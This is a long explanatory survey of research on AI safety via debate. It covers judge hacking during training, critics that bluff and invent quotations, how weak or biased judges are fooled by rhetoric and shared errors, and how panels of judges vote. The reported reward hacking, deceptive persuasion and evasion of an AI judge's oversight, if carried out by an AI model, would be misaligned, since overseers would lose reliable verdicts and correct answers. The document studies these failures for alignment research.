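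The size of the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they concede this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also did only one run with correct answers as the reward, so the 45% depends partly on chance variation in that run.

Alice also learned more slowly in debate. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained her solutions. Some of the delay in judge hacking may have come from this slower learning rather than from Bob, but slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, Alice seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and her accuracy held after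 that.

### What Alice and Bob learned

When Alice worked alone, she learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and add comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared about 90% of the time, and by 60% they appeared almost always. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other habits, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

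One version of Bob's instructions told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob behaved much the same under both. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, quibbled about ambiguous wording and hardly ever conceded. The first version called for what the Indian classification would count as a truth-seeking debate, but the reward made it a victory-seeking one.

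When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she began badly, but the reward eventually overrode the instruction and she reached a similar peak. They call this a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training might not stop so easily.

When Alice was trained on a fifth of the problems, her success with the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics she learned when she was rewarded for correct answers instead. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judge hacking spreads more easily because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. Similarly, once the charity's treasurer knows that the judge misreads a handwritten 1, she can use this on any set of accounts, but she has to add up each new set from the beginning.

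### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Bob's criticism slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With the reply, Alice was almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and Bob's criticism alone. An extra speech can therefore partly make up for a judge's weakness. In preliminary runs, the reply did not help the normal judge, presumably because Bob's criticism already kept its verdicts stable.

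The weakened judge's coefficient started lower, but with the reply it declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did without one. The researchers infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, a mediocre judge may be good enough as long as training doesn't make its verdicts much worse. This inference rests on one pair of settings, though, and the researchers also found that a less reliable judge slows learning.

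The arguments before the weakened judge were poor. Bob mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and made accusations, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A program like the one that verified quotations in the reading experiments could easily have exposed Bob's invented quotations, but not his false claims about arithmetic.

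Another test suggests that the judge also limited what a good critic could achieve. The researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to say accurately whether her solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn what worked, or too hard to change.

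### The cost of limiting the critic

These results depended on a limit to the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They got similar results with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, each with a penalty for going over. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

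They conclude that debate training probably produces judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. Bob has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might think of. This does no harm in the complexity theorems, because the judge there makes no mistakes. If the judge can't recognise a false attack, going second helps Bob whether or not Alice is right.

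A word limit can also keep out good criticism. Suppose Alice's proof overlooks a case that arises only when two numbers share a factor. Bob might need one paragraph to describe the case and another to show that it changes the answer. If the limit forces him to leave out the second, the judge may dismiss his objection as a quibble, and Alice earns a reward for an incomplete proof. Hippias's timekeeper would also have risked cutting off good objections. Researchers can find a workable limit by trial when they know the answers, but otherwise they can't easily tell whether a limit is stopping tricks or valid objections.

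Other remedies did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her performance later fell faster. In preliminary runs, allowing draws was no better than having no critic.

Kenton and colleagues don't object in principle to Bob's dishonesty, and compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Bob is doing his job if his attacks teach her to solve problems correctly. On this view, a judge can be wrong quite often and still be useful.

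### Bad verdicts and better solutions

Another 2026 experiment is a clear case of this. It used a setup much like that of Kenton and colleagues, with Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other it spoke again after the proposer replied. The proposer's accuracy increased in every run. With the weaker judge, it ended higher after debate than after training without a critic, but lower than after training on correct answers.

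In the longer version, the verdicts became much worse after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and sometimes to approve of a solution at first and then turn against it in the final speech. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also got worse, but more slowly.

The solutions kept improving because reinforcement learning depends on which solutions do better than others. Suppose the judge approves 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, its accuracy is 54%, barely better than tossing a coin. But a right solution is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. The treasurer's error-prone judge was useful for the same reason. If the critic learned to defeat right and wrong solutions equally often, this difference would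 disappear, and Alice's counterpart would have nothing to learn from.

The errors were also less harmful, since this critic led the judge to reject correct solutions, whereas Alice on her own had led it to approve wrong ones. But the judge was rewarding the critic for misleading it.

The evidence is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The critic also always had the last word. When Kenton and colleagues gave Alice the last word, the weakened judge became more reliable. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that speaking order caused the difference in results, but its effect would be easy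 to test.

Earlier work on training debaters focused on whether it made judges' verdicts more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first such gain, after a 2023 attempt had found no significant increase. According to Kenton and colleagues, the 2024 paper used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned debaters to the wrong one half of the time. The debaters couldn't learn to give better answers, because they didn't choose which answer to defend.

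Carefully designing the rewards to fit a theory's assumptions hasn't solved the problem either. Guan and Hou did this in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained language models to play a prover–estimator game on long texts, but they report misaligned incentives. Carro and colleagues still describe the exploitation of judges in debate training as an open challenge.

### Whether the critic has to improve

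Training Bob causes much of the trouble, so a fixed critic would be safer if it worked as well. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether it does without training any model. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated a solver that submits whichever of up to 20 attempts scores best with the judge. This selection imitates some of the pressure of training, and the researchers could apply it to each player separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches, and Qwen3.6-35B gave one-word verdicts.

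Without a critic, choosing the programs that the judge rated highest lowered their accuracy. The same procedure raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval isn't always harmful. Adding a critic improved accuracy overall and prevented the decline on programs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Adding a reply helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

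This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, or did worse. The results may differ because picking the best of 20 attempts gives a solver little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while training on thousands of rewards gives it much more. Once the solver has learned to get past the critic, only a critic that also learns can catch up. Arcadia Alignment's researchers consider this possible, and warn that their main comparison covers only 28 questions, too few to detect small benefits from a better critic.

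In one of their examples, a weak judge reached a correct verdict for a bad reason. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a branching diagram, but its formula was wrong. One critique failed to find a case that would prove this, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. According to a stronger critique, the correct answer for a diagram with a centre and two outer points was 4, but the program would give 6. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

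The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the outer points, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The critic correctly said that the program failed but gave the wrong expected output. A judge that had to answer in one word could hardly have checked either number. It may have been convinced because the counterexample was specific, in which case a critic could learn through training to invent specific counterexamples.

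### Frozen judges and trained ones

All these judges stayed fixed while the debaters adapted to them. Another 2026 experiment compared a fixed judge with one that could learn, using a new version of the pixel game that Irving and colleagues played with handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of the 36 squares in a picture. A program worked out the best play for each side, so the result didn't depend on the debaters' skill.

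The frozen judge had learned to recognise pictures from randomly chosen squares. When a single adviser chose the squares, the judge became less accurate as the adviser got better at finding squares that would convince it. The loss ranged from 3.1 to 22.8 points across six collections of pictures. When an opponent chose half the squares, accuracy with both players at full strength was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the starting level. The starting level was the accuracy from averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares. Debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points at any level of player strength, so the opponent mostly prevented harm and added little knowledge.

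The researchers then trained the judge on correct labels while the players adapted to it. After that, no form of debate clearly beat the single adviser. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the adviser's answer, accuracy was 94.4% with the adviser alone and 94.1% in the best debate. The trained judge mostly accepted the adviser's answer, but it discounted bad evidence enough that lying usually gave no advantage.

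These results suggest that much of debate's success in training may come from the judge's fixed weaknesses, and little from the mechanism in the complexity theorems. But players in this setting could only reveal squares. They couldn't make arguments, such as explaining an inference that the judge would have missed. Most of the pictures could also be recognised from random squares, whereas hard questions can rarely be answered from random pieces of evidence. And training a judge in this way requires correct answers, which developers lack for the questions on which they most need a judge.

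### The judge's ability or the capability gap

A stronger judge is harder to hack, which may be due to its own ability or to the smaller capability gap between it and the debaters. If ability matters, a developer could test one judge thoroughly and keep using it as the debaters improve, but if the gap matters, that same judge may become unsafe. Weakening the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, can't separate the two explanations because it both lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap.

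Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them with 12 pairings of small models. A model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge answered yes or no to whether each solution was correct, without any debate. Wang measured how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The table shows five of the judges paired with the smaller model, and each judge's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

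| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

Wang defined the depth of hacking as how far approval of wrong answers had risen from its starting level towards 100%. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between this depth and the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that discriminated better were usually hacked less deeply. Depth's correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval includes zero.

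Two comparisons chosen in advance are also evidence against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how quickly hacking develops. In one, a 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B model than a 7B judge had over the 1.5B model. If the gap determined the speed, hacking should have taken at least as long with the 3B judge, but it reached its halfway point 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison gave a result in the same direction.

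Even so, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. This is partly because the measure of the gap combines the judge's AUC with the accuracy of the model in training, and there were only two such models, so the two measures largely rose and fell together.

Wang's experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the debaters. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised. The remaining judge was smaller but solved 58.5% of the problems, against 61% for the model in training, so the two were about equally able. That pairing showed no sign of a gap effect, but the judge came from a different model family, and the comparison judge had been fooled to nearly the maximum the measure can record. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and none of the judges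 reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 performed the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the numbers.

There is other evidence that a judge needn't be weaker than a model to be fooled by it. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge had only 8 billion parameters, but its deceptive responses beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. A strict judge isn't necessarily safe either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge that wrongly approved the fewest answers at the start (44%) wrongly approved the most after one round of training (93%). Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

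Size is a poor guide to choosing a judge. The three largest judges in Wang's table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet late in training one approved 47% of wrong answers and another 89%. Testing how well judges told right answers from wrong ones before training ranked these three in the right order, but this test has exceptions. For example, the small judge in the twelfth pairing had almost the same AUC as a Llama judge assessing the same model, but the model learned to fool the small judge sooner and more thoroughly.

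## Whether any judge is neutral: prior beliefs, rhetoric and panels

A judge who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones can still lean towards one side. Suppose three people judge a debate about whether a river is clean enough to swim in. Anna has believed for years that the river is filthy. Ben has no opinion, but he trusts whoever sounds more like a scientist. Clara and one of the speakers trained in the same laboratory, where they learned a faulty way of reading a test for bacteria. None of the three stands to gain from the verdict, and none feels the passion or hatred that Varadarāja wanted to keep off a panel.

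An organiser would need a different check for each of these failings. Anna will say what she thinks if the organiser asks her before the debate. Ben will truthfully say that he has no view, and his weakness appears only when the organiser changes how a speech sounds but keeps the same evidence. Clara could pass both checks, so the organiser has to compare her mistakes with the speaker's to catch her.

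### People who began with a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment around judges like Anna. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). For each, they wrote one true and one false general belief, and ten narrower questions, each with two possible answers. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than an existing market. About half of the judges in each condition held the false general belief.

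The experiment collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, each of whom judged one exchange. They gave an answer and their confidence in it before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed. In consultancy, the judge could also ask questions.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed near 50% with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). These changes are hard to compare because the other four groups all began between 50% and 52%, so some of the debate group's rise may be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Final accuracy was only nine points higher with debate than with consultancy. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, and a nine-point difference between groups that small could easily be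 chance.

Other results make it more likely that debate did help. A second group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after its members read debates alone, before they discussed them. A third group's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but accuracy rose in all three groups.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes a judge's general belief or only the answer to one question. They had another group read a debate about one question and then answer a different one about the same development. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question they had read about. One would expect this if the debate had changed the underlying belief, but the result is not clearly better than guessing.

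Confident verdicts were also more often correct. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the cut-off to 85% added only one more percentage point and left just over a quarter of the verdicts. People who were unsure before the debate gained about four points more than people who were sure, which could again be chance.

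### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows the accuracy of several models to which nobody had assigned a belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
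| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the debaters could add little. Gemma-3-4B, by far the smallest model in the table, could also answer most of the questions correctly on its own, but after the debate it did no better than chance. Debate makes a judge like this less accurate, because a skilled case for the wrong answer overrides the correct one it would have given alone.

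The researchers then wrote a prior belief into the AI judges' instructions. The next table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Averaged over both beliefs, Claude's accuracy hardly changed under either method. But debate moved each group further towards its assigned belief, while consultancy moved both groups towards the middle, possibly because a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, and a consultant defending the other answer doesn't provide one. This doesn't make consultancy the better method, since the consultant defended the wrong answer half of the time and persuaded many judges to abandon the correct one.

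With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself the most, but it still rose only from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with a false belief, although it was the only model that debate significantly helped without one. So a developer who tests a judge on subjects where it has no fixed view may learn little about how it will behave on subjects where it has one.

However, an assigned belief is a poor imitation of a real one. The instructions told the models to answer from a given point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat these instructions as conflicting. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view.

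An earlier experiment used claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong beliefs. It recruited people with mainstream and sceptical views, and they judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. On Covid-19, the two groups were about equally accurate after debates. Debate's advantage was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2%) than for sceptics (4.7%) because the mainstream group had done worse with a consultant. That difference between the groups could be chance, so the results don't show that debate mostly helps people who are already closer to the truth.

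In that experiment, assigned beliefs did not seem to make AI judges less accurate. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time without a persona and 78.5% of the time when it played a person with a particular age, education, politics and set of views about Covid-19. The people it imitated were right 70.1% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may differ in how far the assigned belief overrode what the model knew. In their own experiment, the belief bore directly on the answer.

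### A judge who has seen the machine's answer

A judge can also get a prior belief from the AI system under supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people assess its answer.

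The list didn't help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers without research would have done just as well. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants still became more confident in its answer after their research, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

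Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes may miss the decisive fact whether or not GPT-4 is right. GPT-4's list of suggestions was a poor guide to such facts. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer.

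Recchia and colleagues plausibly call this confirmation bias, but their experiment can't measure how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the answer first, because every participant saw it before starting the research. People who researched the same questions without seeing it might have reached some of the same wrong conclusions.

Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone, and thought that the participants' questioning of the model had contributed. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants had taken fewer turns when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Participants did best when they asked the model nothing.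 Much of the gain might have come from simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

Suppose a woman knows 30% of the answers on a multiple-choice test with four options per question and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. A model whose strengths are unrelated to hers scores 60%. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she can expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, which beats both scores even though she hasn't assessed any of the model's arguments. But if a later model scores 98% and knows everything she knows, she can't improve on its score, because she catches none of its mistakes.

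The transcripts don't prove that participants worked this way, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. But if they did, it would explain why the pattern disappeared on questions about stories they had no time to finish, since nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debates. In a preliminary experiment, they showed people one AI-written argument for each answer, and those people scored 73%, no better than the 75% that the model achieved alone. In some forms of debate, an experimenter assigns the answers that two copies of a model defend, so the judge can't tell which answer the model would have chosen. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, however, the judge knows that the solution under attack is Alice's. If Alice is usually right, a judge who has noticed this will start out favoring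 her, and Bob will have the most trouble persuading the judge in the few cases where Alice is wrong.

### The same evidence in different words

Ben's weakness is harder to study, because somebody has to change the style of an argument without changing its substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried this with four detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of them guilty. Each side set out some facts, argued its case and then replied to the other. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and reply, using one of four techniques:

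- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's view with an early framing;
- verbosity, or longer speeches;
- jargon that sounds professional but adds no information;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two possibilities.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right. The rewritten speeches moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a case that would otherwise divide judges equally, a debater would win about 59% of the time when using these techniques and 41% when the opponent used them. The techniques helped whichever side used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

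No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only a fraction of the participants saw each technique. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of the judges they persuaded may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

The researchers also showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one judge, and ordinary long-winded or technical speeches may have much less effect. This objection is weaker for AI debate than it would be elsewhere, because training also selects for whatever sways a judge.

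A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the rewritten speeches. Liu and colleagues left the other side's words unchanged from the original debate, so no debater could point out a fallacy or ask what jargon meant. Vācaspatimiśra's judges relied on the cheated debater to complain and identify the trick. The experiment shows that people can be swayed by these techniques when nobody complains, but not how much of the effect would remain against a live opponent, or whether the techniques would cancel out if both sides used them.

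After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the side with the rewritten speeches. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps noticing the technique helped them resist it. But people who had already rejected a speaker may have been more willing to call that speaker biased.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but each story had a fixed order. The two stories in which the correct debater spoke first may just have been easier to solve than the two in which that debater spoke second.

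Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. The rest, who wrote about matters such as motive and opportunity, were right 46% of the time. It would be easy to test whether a checklist that directs judges to physical evidence improves their verdicts. The checklist may not help if the people who think of such evidence unprompted are better at detective stories.

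### Judges who make the same mistakes as a party

AI judges have a failing much like Clara's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges give better marks to models that resemble them. Nine language models, without an answer key, marked answers that 39 models had given to 8,707 hard questions. The test required a measure of how closely a judge resembled the model it was marking.

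Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because any two good models agree often. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their agreement is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this older measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking into account how much probability each model gave to each option.

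All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Accuracy could explain much of this, since a capable judge will resemble other capable models, which deserve good marks. But a relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had been right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

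Goel and colleagues compare judges that favour similar models to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. The comparison may be a little unfair to the judges, because a judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the resulting answer correct in good faith, just as Clara would accept the speaker's reading of the bacteria test. To that extent, favouring a similar model is another form of prior belief, which the judge shares with one party.

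When two copies of one model debate, the judge's resemblance to them doesn't favour either side. But the judge and both debaters may make the same mistake, which would then go unchallenged. Elasky and colleagues used a judge and debaters from the same developer in all five of their pairs, so some shared errors are likely, though they didn't measure them.

A judge unlike the debaters may also be a better teacher. In a separate test with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more, presumably because the weaker one knew things the stronger one didn't. But such judges may be getting harder to find, since the researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

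### How a vote helps and when it doesn't

Even if no single judge is neutral, a panel might be, provided its members lean in different directions. A majority vote of three judges is right when at least two of them are right. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, of cases, because any of the three may be the one who errs. The total is 78.4%, which matches the roughly 78% given earlier for an Indian panel.

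On most panels, the judges' errors will be partly correlated. Suppose one question in five misleads every judge, and on the rest each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge still scores 70% overall, but a panel gains much less than it would if all errors were independent.

| Judges | One | Three | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, unrelated errors | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
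| Right 70% of the time, a trap in one question in five | 70% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| Right 70% of the time, identical errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 40% of the time, unrelated errors | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

The traps hardly affect a panel of three, but they prevent a panel of any size from passing 80%. Training could lower that ceiling, because a debater rewarded for judge hacking would learn to turn more questions into traps. A large panel can therefore correct its members' individual mistakes very well and still accept a falsehood that appeals to all of them.

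Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can also distort a panel's plain average without limit. Suppose three judges would score an answer 3, 4 and 4 out of 10, but the last is corrupted and gives it 10. The average rises from 3.7 to 5.7, while the middle score stays at 4. The paper's method combines scores in a more elaborate way that resists such outliers as long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupt. This protects a panel against one bribed or broken member, but not against a bias that most members share.

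### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel, pooling the verdicts of people who had read debates and counting them as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the highest that people reached under any method in the experiment.

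The rise of almost 20 points came mostly from the debate and makes voting look more effective than it was. Individually, the same people had been right about 47% of the time before the debates and 61.3% afterwards. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time, so it lowered the starting score and slightly raised the final one. A simple vote count added about one point to individual accuracy after a debate, and weighting votes by confidence added about four.

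Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, one person discussed the question with two AI models instructed to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Aristotle expected the many to judge well because each person understands a different part. The people in these groups had all read the same debate, on a subject few of them knew, so they had little to tell one another.

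The researchers assigned beliefs to the judges on the AI panels. Each panel had a one-judge majority, which held the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. The table shows how often the panels were right in the end.

| Panel | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
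| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion until they agree | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Different models, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |

A panel that ignored the debate and voted according to its instructions would be right about half of the time. The low scores in the table therefore mean that hearing a debate seldom led a panel to overturn a mistaken majority, not that AI panels are bad judges in general. Debate produced no significant gain under either voting rule, and panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Even panels of seven copies with weighted voting, which scored 62.1% after the debate, had scored 63.1% before it.

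Forcing the judges to agree did the most damage, surprisingly in panels with a true majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% after the debate to 81.9% after they had to reach a consensus. When agreement was compulsory, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5.1% of majority judges. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

Among copies of Claude, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave way more often than one who was alone in having the wrong answer (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference may be chance, and the judges who defended the false answer were following an instruction to believe it, so they weren't lying in any ordinary sense.

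With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of Claude copies lost about three points. In the mixed panels, minority judges switched to the majority's answer 27.8% of the time when they were wrong, but only 11.1% of the time when they were right. It is unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement, because the researchers had also given these judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details.

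The experiment partly tested a proposal from Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this danger. It also predicts that majority voting will preserve any error that most jurors share, however many jurors there are, and the results with copies of Claude matched this prediction.

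Voudouris and his co-authors also think that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find, and no experiment has tested whether one can. The debaters here defended statements the researchers had written, so they could not search for a falsehood that would fool most of the panel. The diverse panels also never voted, although voting worked better than discussion for copies of Claude. If seven different models voted without discussion, each would at least make only its own errors, and a dishonest debater would have to mislead four of them separately with the same speech.
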